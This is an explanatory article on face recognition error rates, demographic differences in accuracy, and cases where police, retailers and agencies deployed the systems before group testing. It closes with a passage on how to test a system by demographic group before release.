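# Face recognition released before demographic testing, and human over-reliance on automated matches

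## How a face recognition match is produced and what its error rates mean

Face recognition is software that compares photographs of faces, either to check that people are who they claim to be or to put a name to an unknown face. Phones use it to unlock, border gates to compare travellers with their passports, and shops and police forces to look for particular people in a crowd or to search for a suspect. Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues began the research in the mid-1960s, with a system that needed a person to mark points on each face by hand. Accuracy improved greatly after 2014, when developers turned to deep neural networks, programs that learn from huge sets of labelled photographs to ignore changes of lighting, angle and age. By 2023 the leading algorithms could search 12 million police mugshots and return the right entry 99.9% of the time, according to *Facial Recognition Technology*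 (2024), an expert review from the US National Academies.

That number was measured on standardised photographs of cooperative people whose pictures were already in the collection. It doesn't show how the software performs on a blurred still from a shop camera or on a person who is not in the collection, or whether errors fall more often on women, Black people or old people. Companies and police forces have repeatedly put face recognition into use before anyone had measured those differences, or after they had been measured. The usual reassurance is that a person checks every match, but how much there is to check depends on what the software returns and on which of several error rates the seller is quoting.

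### From photograph to score

The process starts with a probe image, the photograph of the person to be identified. A detector finds the face in it, straightens it and crops it. A neural network then turns the pixels into a list of numbers called a template. Finally, a comparator takes two templates and computes a single number, the similarity score, usually from the distance or angle between them. The network typically receives a face between 112 and 256 pixels across, which is too coarse to show pores or single hairs. At that resolution, the image may not show a small mole that would let a careful human tell twins apart.

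The similarity score is not the probability that the two photographs show the same person, though vendors often call it a confidence score. Each developer picks its own scale. Some run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and the National Academies mention one that runs to 19,000. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial algorithms. Using airport photographs, it reports the score at which each algorithm would wrongly return somebody in only 3 of every 10,000 searches for people whose picture was not on file. That score was 0.659 for an algorithm from NEC, 0.818 for one from VisionLabs and 2,362 for one from Idemia. A score of 0.8 therefore means very little without knowing which algorithm produced it.

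A low score does not show that two photographs are of different people, because an out-of-focus photograph of someone can score low against a good photograph of the same person.

The system's owner sets a threshold, and the system reports a match when the score is above it. Owners often start from the vendor's recommendation, and investigators sometimes lower the threshold for a serious crime. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but more missed ones, and no setting eliminates both kinds of error.

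### One face against one, and one face against many

Verification compares one face with one claimed identity, as when a phone checks whether the person unlocking it is its owner. Identification searches for one face in a gallery of stored photographs, which may be mugshots, driving licence photos or pictures scraped from the internet. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), estimates that about one in ten US police departments uses face recognition. Police use it mostly for identification.

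Police run such searches in two different ways. In live use, they already know whom they want and are trying to find where that person is. Cameras photograph passers-by, and the system immediately compares each face with a gallery called a watchlist. It alerts an officer only if a match score reaches the threshold. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), a British government table, lists one such operation at Holyhead, which used a watchlist of 4,867 and a threshold of 0.64. In eleven minutes one evening, the system scanned 450 faces and produced one alert, which was correct.

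In a retrospective search, an investigator has a picture of a stranger, perhaps from a shop camera, and wants a name. The police usually set no threshold. The system sorts the gallery by similarity and returns the top 10, 50 or 200 faces as a candidate list, which an examiner goes through.

A search without a threshold always returns candidates, even when the person sought is not in the gallery. If the man in the shop has never been arrested, a search of arrest photographs still returns a ranked list of fifty faces, all of them wrong. The National Academies therefore put the false positive rate at 100% when software searches for absent people without a threshold. They add that no algorithm can yet report that a person is missing from the gallery without becoming worse at finding people who are in it.

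Investigators accept false candidates because a search without a threshold can find someone who would otherwise be missed. When NIST searched 12 million mugshots with one badly blurred photograph, only two algorithms found the right person, ranking him 16th and 42nd. Any sensible threshold would have excluded him. But even in the better case, 15 innocent people ranked above him, and someone would have to rule out each of them.

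A big gallery also makes the wrong candidates more convincing. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on gallery size, which consistently shows that as the gallery grows, the best-scoring stranger looks more like the probe, while the scores for the right person hardly change. The paper also reports that in the search that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams, who was innocent, the Michigan State Police had a list of 243 candidates, and the examiner picked the ninth.

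### The error rates

A false positive is a match reported between two different people, and a false negative is a missed match between two images of the same person. Both errors can happen in verification and in identification, but the error rates have different names in each because they measure different things.

In verification, the false match rate is the share of one-to-one comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as matches. Identification rates are instead calculated per search. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one candidate. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person. The false negative identification rate is the remainder of those searches, so a system that finds 97% of the people it should find misses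 3%.

A false positive rate is almost useless without the corresponding false negative rate, and vice versa, because a system's owner can make either one look excellent by moving the threshold. Testers therefore fix one rate and report the other. In their airport study, Grother and colleagues ran about 127,000 searches for people who were not on board against each of 567 simulated flights, some 72 million searches in total, and ranked the top score from each search. They set the threshold at the 21,575th highest score, which allowed false positives in 0.03% of searches, and then counted the travelers the system failed to match. With 420 travelers in the gallery, the VisionLabs algorithm failed to match 0.13% of travelers. With 42,000 in the gallery and the threshold reset to keep the same false positive rate, it failed to match 0.61%.

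A demographic differential is a difference in an error rate between groups defined by race, sex, age or a combination of them. False negatives come mostly from poor photographs. A camera that underexposes dark skin, for example, loses detail needed for matching, and better lighting helps. The National Academies put false negative rates below 1% for current algorithms and cooperative subjects, with small differences between groups. For most algorithms, false positives are more common among women, the very young and the old. For many, they are also more common among people of African, East Asian and South Asian descent. These differences persist in well-lit, standard photographs. Some algorithms developed in China show the reverse pattern, with low rates for East Asian faces and raised ones for white faces, which suggests that the training data is a cause. Depending on the algorithm and the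 groups compared, the false positive rate for one group can be ten, a hundred or even a thousand times the rate for another.

NIST tested software from the German firm Cognitec, which the New South Wales police used until they disabled it, and found that it misidentified West Africans almost seven times as often as Europeans. Its highest false match rate, according to Biometric Update's *NSW Police abandons Cognitec’s facial recognition*, was 0.538%, for West African women aged 65 and over. That is about one false match in every 186 comparisons with a stranger.

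On a phone, a high false match rate for one group may go unnoticed for years because nearly everyone who tries to unlock a phone owns it, but it still makes phones owned by people in that group less secure. In a search, the same flaw can produce more false matches as the gallery grows, because the photo is compared with more faces.

### What a large gallery does to a small error rate

Suppose the system compares a probe with each of N gallery faces, none of which is the right person, and suppose every comparison carries the same chance of a false match, FMR. The probe gets past one face without a false match with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, it gets past all N with probability (1 − FMR)^N. So the chance of at least one false candidate is

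FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

where FPIR is the false positive identification rate. When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, the result is close to N × FMR. Both forms appear in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a technical note from 2022.

With a false match rate of one in a million, about 9.5% of searches of a gallery of 100,000 for people who are not in it will return a false candidate. For a group whose false match rate is ten times higher, one in 100,000, the figure is about 63%.

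| Gallery size | FMR of 1 in 1,000,000 | FMR of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The two groups look almost alike in the bottom row only because nearly every search returns at least one false candidate. The second group still averages ten false candidates per search, compared with one for the first.

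The formula is an idealisation, and its weakest assumption is that the comparisons are independent. All N comparisons use the same probe, and a face that resembles one stranger in the gallery tends to resemble others. Errors therefore cluster, so fewer searches go wrong than the formula predicts, but the same people are affected repeatedly. The formula fails completely for identical twins, because current algorithms cannot tell them apart at any usable threshold.

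The 63% figure also depends on the higher rate applying to everyone in the gallery, but it usually applies mainly to people of the same group. NIST's note accounts for this by using a separate false match rate for each pair of groups and counting how many people of each group are in the gallery. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 people in the gallery belong to the probe's group and match falsely at a rate of one in 100,000, while the other 90,000 do so at one in a million. The chance of a false candidate is then about 17%. If the group makes up half the gallery, as it might in a set of arrest photographs from a city that arrests its members more often, the chance is about 42%. Two cities using the same algorithm and threshold can therefore get quite different differentials if the makeup of their galleries differs.

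Most search algorithms run N separate comparisons, one for each image in the gallery, and sort the results. NIST reports that a significant minority work differently, and some of these adjust their scores so that the false positive rate stays level as the gallery grows. The only way to learn the false positive rate of these algorithms for a demographic group is to run searches and count the false positives.

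### Per scan or per alert

The same number of incorrect alerts gives very different error rates depending on whether it is divided by faces scanned or by alerts. The Western Australia Police Force ran a live trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, using cameras on or near marked police vehicles. According to the force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025), the trial would use an NEC algorithm and officers would treat each alert as a line of enquiry. The force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives final figures of 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts. The force reports an error rate of 0.00065%, which is the 9 incorrect alerts divided by all faces scanned. Divided by alerts, the rate is 3.1%. In an interim update quoted in Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, 8 incorrect alerts were 0.0009% of about 905,000 scans and 3.8% of 209 alerts.

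Each scan is a search, and almost nobody who walks past is on the watchlist, so 0.00065% is a fair estimate of the false positive identification rate at the threshold the police chose. A passer-by can use it to judge how likely a wrong alert is. An officer looking at an alert needs the 3.1%, the share of alerts that were wrong, which depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd, not just on the software. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced only 15 alerts. If wrong alerts arose there at the same rate per face as in the whole trial, one or two of the 15 would have been wrong, roughly a tenth.

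Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* wrongly called the 0.00065% a "false match rate". That term refers to single comparisons, and each scan involved thousands of them. AAP's *AI assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people* put the watchlist at 8,000 people. With a gallery of that size, using 0.00065% as the false match rate in the formula above would predict some 70,000 wrong alerts over the trial, but the police counted nine.

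Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia proposed a third denominator, the 122 people arrested. According to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), he argued that nobody will know the error rate until the courts have dealt with them. But acquittals would not measure the cameras' errors, because a court may acquit someone whom the cameras identified correctly. His objection does point to what the per-scan figure leaves out, which is what happens to people after an alert. Police commissioner Col Blanch said that none of the nine misidentified people was arrested, and that each error led to a conversation and some questions. Officers were supposed to check every alert before acting on it, but police still approached all nine.

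The trial cannot show whether such errors fall more heavily on some groups. Nine errors are too few to compare, and the comparison would also need the number of people scanned in each group. Those numbers are unavailable because the system immediately and automatically deletes the data on everyone who triggers no alert, which protects privacy.

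## Why products were released before they had been tested by demographic group

Critics would call a system like the one in Western Australia untested, a word people use for three different situations. In the first, nobody has measured errors by demographic group. In the second, somebody has, but on an earlier version of the software, at a different threshold, or with well-lit portraits when the buyer uses street cameras. In the third, a developer or owner ran a test, saw a difference between groups and released the product anyway. An owner with no figures needs a test, and an owner with figures from different conditions needs to find out how far they apply to its own system. Neither remedy helps where the people in charge already knew of the difference.

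### What researchers had found by 2019

In 2012, well before most of the releases described below, Brendan Klare and colleagues found that systems used by US police were less accurate on women, Black people and adults aged 18 to 30. Developers could easily miss this because they tested their systems on collections of photographs that contained few such people. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that the best-known collection, a set of celebrity faces, was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One research team had reported 97.35% accuracy on it, with no breakdown by race or sex. A newer US government collection, meant to be geographically diverse, held photographs of 500 people, of whom 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. A system could fail on all 22 and still score over 95%.

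Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale. In April and May 2017 the two researchers ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female. The table gives the share of wrong guesses.

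| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Microsoft could have truthfully advertised 93.7% accuracy without telling buyers that its error rate for darker-skinned women was one in five. The South African portraits had consistent pose and lighting and showed people of many skin tones, yet Microsoft's only errors on them were on darker-skinned women, so poor photographs don't explain the gap.

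*Gender Shades* tested three products that classified faces as male or female. It did not test face recognition, which identifies people. People have since cited its results against face recognition, and NIST's researchers complained about this in 2019. Errors in the two tasks are only loosely related. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tested both kinds of software on the same photographs. The sex classifiers again did worst on African-American women, but the photographs they misclassified were less likely than others to produce a false match and more likely to produce a missed match.

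In December 2019, NIST published the first large study of demographic differences in face recognition software. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US mugshots, visa files, immigration applications and border crossings. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 or more, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. Most one-to-one algorithms produced two to five times as many false positives for women as for men. In the mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indians, who had received little attention in the debate.

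The study also helps to explain why earlier researchers had understated the problem. Most academic papers set the false positive rate at the same level for every group and then compared false negatives, which hid the larger of the two differences. In practice, a system's owner sets one threshold for everybody, and the false positive rate then differs from group to group.

These figures describe prototypes from 2019, and nobody should quote them for products on sale in 2026, though the National Academies' review shows that the demographic differences had not gone away by 2024. NIST has kept testing under a new programme name and reports results for each algorithm. There is no single current number for the whole technology. Grother and colleagues declined to calculate one even in 2019, comparing it to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. A buyer has to look up the results for the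 version it is about to buy.

### South Wales Police and the duty to check

South Wales Police began a trial of live face recognition in April 2017, using NeoFace Watch, software from the Japanese company NEC. Edward Bridges, who had been near the cameras on two occasions, sued. The Court of Appeal's judgment, *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), was based partly on the public sector equality duty, which requires British public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The force wrote an equality assessment in April 2017, headed "Initial Assessment", and never wrote another.

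A lower court had found "an air of unreality" in the complaint, because nobody had shown that this software was biased. The Court of Appeal agreed that there was no such evidence but held that the lower court had reasoned backwards, because the duty exists to make an authority look for information it might otherwise overlook. The duty requires only reasonable enquiries, and South Wales Police had not made them. The force's own operating procedure normally kept under-18s off the watchlist because the system was less accurate on immature faces, so the force could not claim to be unaware that accuracy differed between demographic groups.

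The force offered evidence from one of its officers, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts from 2017 and 2018. Of these, 208 were wrong. The error rate was 66% for alerts on men and 82% for alerts on women, partly because two women had faces so generic that they kept matching strangers. Nearly everyone involved was white. Edgell concluded there was no bias. The judges replied that he could not know this without the race and sex of everyone who had walked past without setting off an alert, and the system had deleted that data. Police in Western Australia were in the same position in 2026.

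In a witness statement, NEC manager Paul Roberts said the company had trained the algorithm on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnicities, but that the exact make-up of the training data was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that the force could not tell whether the software was biased without those details. The court accepted that NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did not release the police from their own duty, which they could not delegate.

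The two experts argued about training data, but testing the algorithm would have given better evidence. Testers can measure an algorithm's errors without seeing its training data, as NIST did when it used labelled photographs to test 189 algorithms as their developers had submitted them. The police could therefore have commissioned a test without learning any trade secrets. Even a balanced training set would not have settled the matter, because training on equal numbers of men and women does not guarantee equal error rates.

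The force also pointed out that two people, one of them a police officer, had to agree with a match before anybody acted on it. The court answered that people make mistakes too, especially when they identify strangers, and that the force learned nothing about the software from checking each match. In response to the argument that this was only a trial, the judges thought that made it more important to gather such information before or during the trial.

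The court did not find the software biased, and the remedy was a declaration that the police force had broken the law. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, read the case as a ruling on whether the government or the person affected has to test a government algorithm, which would make it a substantial win for Bridges. But the judges did not order any testing. They said they "would hope" that other forces would satisfy themselves that everything reasonable had been done.

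### A pharmacy chain, a software vendor and a passport office

In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged similar failings under consumer law by Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of its shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people on its watchlist of suspected shoplifters and troublemakers. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the software's accuracy beforehand or asked either of its two vendors whether they had. One vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly white ones. Over five days, it sent more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops for a single person on the watchlist. One person can't have been in all of those shops, so Rite Aid could have noticed the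 problem simply by counting the alerts.

Rite Aid disputed the FTC's allegations but settled, accepting a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. No court tested the FTC's account. The company called the system a pilot programme in a limited number of stores, although it ran for eight years.

A year later the FTC acted against a vendor, IntelliVision, which sold face recognition for home security systems and smart-home panels and advertised it as free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for this. IntelliVision had also claimed to train its software on millions of faces, when it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and artificial variants of those pictures. Under the settlement, the company may not make claims about accuracy or bias without competent testing to support them. The rule covers only claims, so a vendor that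 says nothing about bias can still sell untested software without breaking it.

The sellers and owners in these American cases had no good figures, but the British passport office had some. Since 2016 it has offered an online checker that tells applicants whether their photograph meets the rules, such as having the eyes open and mouth closed. Home Office documents released under freedom of information law, and reported by *New Scientist* in 2019, show that the department's user research had found that people with very light or very dark skin struggled to get a photograph accepted. Officials nevertheless judged the overall performance "sufficient to deploy". In 2020 the BBC ran more than 1,000 portraits of politicians through the checker, which rated photographs of dark-skinned women as poor quality 22% of the time, against 14% for light-skinned women, 15% for dark-skinned men and 9% for light-skinned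 men.

The checker judges photographs and doesn't identify anyone, so its errors waste people's time and annoy them but don't lead to arrests. It is still the clearest of these cases, because officials had the results for each demographic group and based their decision on the average.

### Mobile Fortify

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify on 20 May 2025. An agent photographs a face, a fingerprint or an identity document with a phone. The app sends the picture to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another agency in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). CBP runs the search and returns possible matches with biographical details.

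US agencies have to publish a list of their uses of AI, and the January 2026 version of DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists Mobile Fortify as high-impact and deployed. By then agents had been using it for eight months. ICE reported that pre-deployment testing was still "in-progress", as were the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, fail-safe and appeal process. ICE wrote that it would identify potential impacts during the impact assessment.

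Democratic lawmakers had asked whether ICE tested the app before release, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. DHS wrote in the inventory that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models, and explained that CBP owns and runs them while ICE's app only displays the results. The blanks in ICE's entry show that the agency, whose officers stop people in the street, had completed no test of its own. CBP had a separate entry, so someone else may have tested the algorithm.

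CBP's supplier is NEC, as the inventory confirmed and Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reported. This counts in the app's favour, because in 2019 NIST rated an NEC prototype as, on many measures, the most accurate it had evaluated, with differences in false positives between demographic groups too small to detect. But NIST tested a prototype, under different conditions from those in which agents use Mobile Fortify. It searched galleries of government portraits and used no images from the internet or surveillance video, whereas an agent might use a phone to photograph an unwilling person at dusk. The government databases behind the app also hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), though a given search may cover only part of them.

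In a coalition letter, EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, wrote that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specific to the app, although an internal analysis had concluded that one was required.

The White House budget office told agencies to complete minimum safeguards for high-impact AI uses by 3 April 2026 and to "safely discontinue" any use that fell short. In January, FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) noted that Mobile Fortify still had several safeguards to finish. DHS did not post its revised inventory until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had by then generally filled in the safeguards for high-impact uses. Anything it filled in for Mobile Fortify came about fourteen months after launch. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy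 and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked what had happened between April and July with the tools that had been missing safeguards.

In June, Cox (2026) reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE planned to offer potentially more than a thousand other agencies a face-scanning app that checks immigration status. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

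### Which explanations hold up

Skewed photograph collections explain much of why products were released before 2018 without demographic testing. Developers tuned their systems, and measured the accuracy they advertised, on faces that were mostly white and male, so people acting in good faith could overlook differences in accuracy between groups. This explanation is much weaker for later releases, because NIST had been giving developers of one-to-one algorithms their results by group since 2017, and from December 2019 anybody could read them. Developers still had an incentive to improve their average results. Grother and colleagues observed that developers entered NIST's tests mainly to reduce their overall false negative rate, which does little for the groups with the most false positives.

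The difficulty of getting enough data is a better excuse for not testing than critics tend to allow. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only 1,270 portraits from public websites to expose error rates of 20% or 30%, but their collection would be nearly useless for measuring false matches. Its roughly 271 darker-skinned women form about 36,600 pairs of different people, so at a false match rate of one in 100,000, testing every pair would produce an average of 0.4 false matches. NIST could measure rates that low because it had millions of photographs from government files. A shop chain can't collect that many, but it can ask its vendor for NIST results on the version it is buying. According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not ask for these or any other results.

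Trust in vendors is the explanation with the strongest evidence. South Wales Police had only NEC's assurance, which it received only in response to a lawsuit. IntelliVision's customers had an advertisement to rely on. ICE relied on CBP, which relied on NEC, so each agency could assume that the organisation before it had done the testing.

Contracts probably made it easier to release products before testing them by demographic group, though few contracts are public and most of the evidence comes from Rite Aid. A buyer who signs a disclaimer of accuracy agrees to take the product without learning from the vendor how accurate it is. A clause requiring the vendor to supply error rates by group, for the version delivered and at the threshold in use, would have addressed much of the Court of Appeal's complaint without revealing any training data.

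All three public bodies in these cases had a duty of some kind. South Wales Police and the Home Office had the equality duty, and ICE had the budget office's rules. But nobody would hold up a release until the figures arrived, so the explanation campaigners usually give first, weak law, needs qualifying. The Court of Appeal ruled more than three years after South Wales Police began its trial, and the FTC acted against Rite Aid three years after the company had switched its system off. The April deadline came and went. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a revised policy that now lets the DHS chief AI officer waive any of the department's internal AI requirements, including outright prohibitions, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. The budget office's rules still apply, but the change removes one more person who might have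 blocked a release.

These problems are worse when a release is called a trial, as South Wales Police and Rite Aid did. US rules give agencies an incentive to do this, because a high-impact tool in a limited pilot is exempt from the minimum safeguards, which agencies then need to apply only "where practicable". FedScoop found that ICE had moved a licence-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status in the July inventory and deleted its safeguard entries. A trial designed to measure differences between demographic groups might be a good reason to release an untested system, but the South Wales and Western Australian trials were not designed to do that.

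Pressure for results is harder to prove, since few officials write it down. The passport office's phrase "sufficient to deploy" comes close to proof, as does the decision of British police chiefs to lower the match threshold on the UK Police National Database when forces complained of losing leads. The chiefs had raised it after learning of a demographic differential. The evidence for Mobile Fortify is circumstantial. It was launched before its safeguards were in place, and there was a plan to expand it while they were late. Pressure probably matters most once a difference is known. Before that, ignorance of the difference is enough to explain a release.

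### The case for releasing sooner

Vendors answer that critics have described the worst algorithms and ignored the best. In a reply to NIST's study, the Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, stressed that the most accurate products showed "undetectable" differences between groups, and that key US government programmes used them. The first point is right, since Grother and colleagues named Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks as developers of search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positive rates between demographic groups.

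This is a good argument for buying one of those algorithms, but it doesn't justify skipping the test. The buyer still has to know that the product uses the algorithm NIST examined and that the buyer's own cameras and gallery don't bring the difference back. NIST's researchers held owners responsible for knowing their algorithm and thought they would usually do well to measure it on their own images. The Association itself wanted people to consider accuracy in the context of each application, which is hard to do without measuring it there.

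Delaying deployment can mean that police miss suspects. One of the two South Wales deployments that Bridges challenged led to two arrests. The other picked out a person who had made a bomb threat at the same event the year before. Police in Western Australia made 122 arrests during their trial, and some of those people might still be at large if the force had spent the year testing. However, the Court of Appeal asked for reasonable enquiries, which a force can make while it is still choosing a supplier.

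The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the US government's shared sign-in service, Login.gov, waited for demographic testing before making face matching generally available. In early 2022 it said that it would not use face recognition for access to benefits and services until a rigorous review had given it confidence that it could do so equitably. It then commissioned a study of five commercial products that compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. The researchers recruited 3,991 people and compared results by age, sex, race and skin tone. Two products had similar results for all groups, within the margin of error, though one of them rejected about one genuine user in ten. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. Login.gov made face matching generally available in October 2024, a month after the researchers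 published their results.

The delay left Login.gov for years without the biometric comparison that a federal identity standard called for. In March 2023 GSA's inspector general reported that officials had misled other agencies by telling them that Login.gov met the standard. GSA had billed those agencies more than $10 million. The study measured how often the products rejected the right person, which is the error that matters most to someone claiming a benefit, but it provides little evidence of how often they would accept the wrong person.

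## How to test a system by demographic group before release

A police force or shop chain that searches a watchlist has to measure more than Login.gov did. For every demographic group, it needs to know how often its system will pick out the wrong person and how often it will miss the right one. It also needs to choose the groups and the limits before seeing the results, because testers who choose them afterward can make almost any system pass.

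### Settling the system, the groups and the limit

The owner should first record the software version and threshold it will use, the size and make-up of the gallery, and the kind of image its cameras produce, because a change in any of these can change the error rates. Essex Police, who have used live face recognition software from the Israeli firm Corsight since August 2024, did not match their threshold to their software. They wrote in an equality assessment that they would set it at "0.6 or above" to keep false positives equitable. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that campaigners at Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from a test of NEC's software, which has its own scale.

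*Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (ISO/IEC 19795-10, 2024) is the international standard for such tests. To conform, testers must write a plan before they start, naming the groups, the error rates and the size of difference that interests them. They must also justify a target sample size and state the risk they accept of reporting a difference that doesn't exist or missing one that does. Afterwards they must report any differences between the test conditions and those in which the system will run.

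The groups should include combinations, because the rates for women and for Black people can both look tolerable while the rate for Black women does not. Under the standard, testers should record each person's group when they take the photographs rather than guess it from the face. A distorting lens, for example, could affect both the guess and the match score, creating a false link between group and accuracy.

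The ISO/IEC standard sets no acceptable difference between groups' error rates, so regulators and buyers have to choose one and decide how to express it. If one group's false match rate is 1% and another's is 3%, the difference is 2 percentage points by subtraction or a factor of 3 by division. For more than two groups, the standard suggests comparing the worst rate with the geometric mean of all the rates, or using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

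The choice between subtracting and dividing error rates matters most when the rates are small. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), a later version of the Essex document, repeats figures that the supplier attributed to a 2022 NIST test, with a false match rate of 0.11% for Black women and 0.05% for white women. Jennings presents the difference of 0.06 percentage points as evidence of fairness, but the rate for Black women is 2.2 times as high. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, NIST held no information to support the figures. A buyer should take such results from the tester's own publications.

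A buyer should limit both the highest error rate of any group and the ratio between groups' error rates. The first limit rejects a system that is equally bad for everyone, and the second catches large relative differences between groups even when all the error rates are low.

### Collecting searches for people inside and outside the gallery

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, found a good way to measure both error rates with the same volunteers. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes its test of the NEC software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. On five days in July and August 2022, 405 people walked past police cameras during real operations on Oxford Street, at Piccadilly Circus and in Cardiff. Most came from agencies that supply film extras, and the rest were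 police cadets aged 12 to 18. They had barcoded badges scanned after each walk, so the testers knew who had passed the cameras and when. The volunteers made about 4,000 walks, roughly ten each.

The police kept the volunteers off the real watchlist and saved the video. NPL then replayed it against a list of 178,000 custody photographs, about 30,000 for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white). NPL added the volunteers' photographs to the list to measure how often the software found them. When those photographs were not on the list, any alert on a volunteer was a false positive. An estimated 132,000 members of the public also walked past, but Mansfield had to ignore alerts on them because nobody knew who they were.

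NPL did not test the officers who would check the alerts. Its results describe the software alone.

### How many searches are enough

Suppose a system wrongly flags a fraction p of people who are not on the watchlist. The chance that it makes no error in n independent searches is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

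because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A tester who sees no errors in 1,000 searches can therefore be confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, takes about 30,000 searches without a single error. The tester needs that many for each group, which makes 180,000 for six combinations of sex and ethnicity. One error raises the requirement to about 47,000 searches per group.

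The 60 Black women in the NEC test made about 600 walks. If they had triggered no false alerts, the upper bound on their false positive rate would have been 0.5%, which is far too high to be reassuring. The test's large watchlist allows a tighter bound. When errors are rare, the false positive rate is roughly proportional to the size of the watchlist, so one search of 178,000 faces is about as informative as 17.8 searches of 10,000 faces. Dividing 0.5% by 17.8 gives a bound of 0.028%, or about 1 in 3,600, for a 10,000-face watchlist. This method fails for algorithms that adjust their scores for watchlist size, so a tester has to check for that first.

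Enlarging the gallery or repeating walks doesn't add people to the test, though. A woman who looks like somebody in the gallery will probably look like that person every time she passes. At a threshold of 0.62, NEC's software produced only two false alerts, both on the same volunteer. Even if none of 60 Black women set off a false alert, as many as nearly 5% of Black women could still have a face that the software mistakes for one in the large gallery. Testers with a fixed budget should recruit more people and ask each for fewer walks.

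### When "no significant difference" means too few errors

The table shows how Mansfield's results changed with the threshold. The last three columns give the number of volunteers with at least one false alert against the 178,000 photographs.

| Threshold | Share of listed people found | Share of walks with a false alert | Asian people wrongly flagged | Black people wrongly flagged | White people wrongly flagged |
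|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

Black volunteers made 29% of the walks but were 22 of the 33 people wrongly flagged at a threshold of 0.56. That imbalance was statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce one so large if the groups had equal error rates. At 0.60, NEC's default, the imbalance was not significant, and Mansfield judged the system equitable at that threshold and above. He estimated that at 0.60, with a watchlist of 10,000, it would wrongly flag about 1 person in 6,000.

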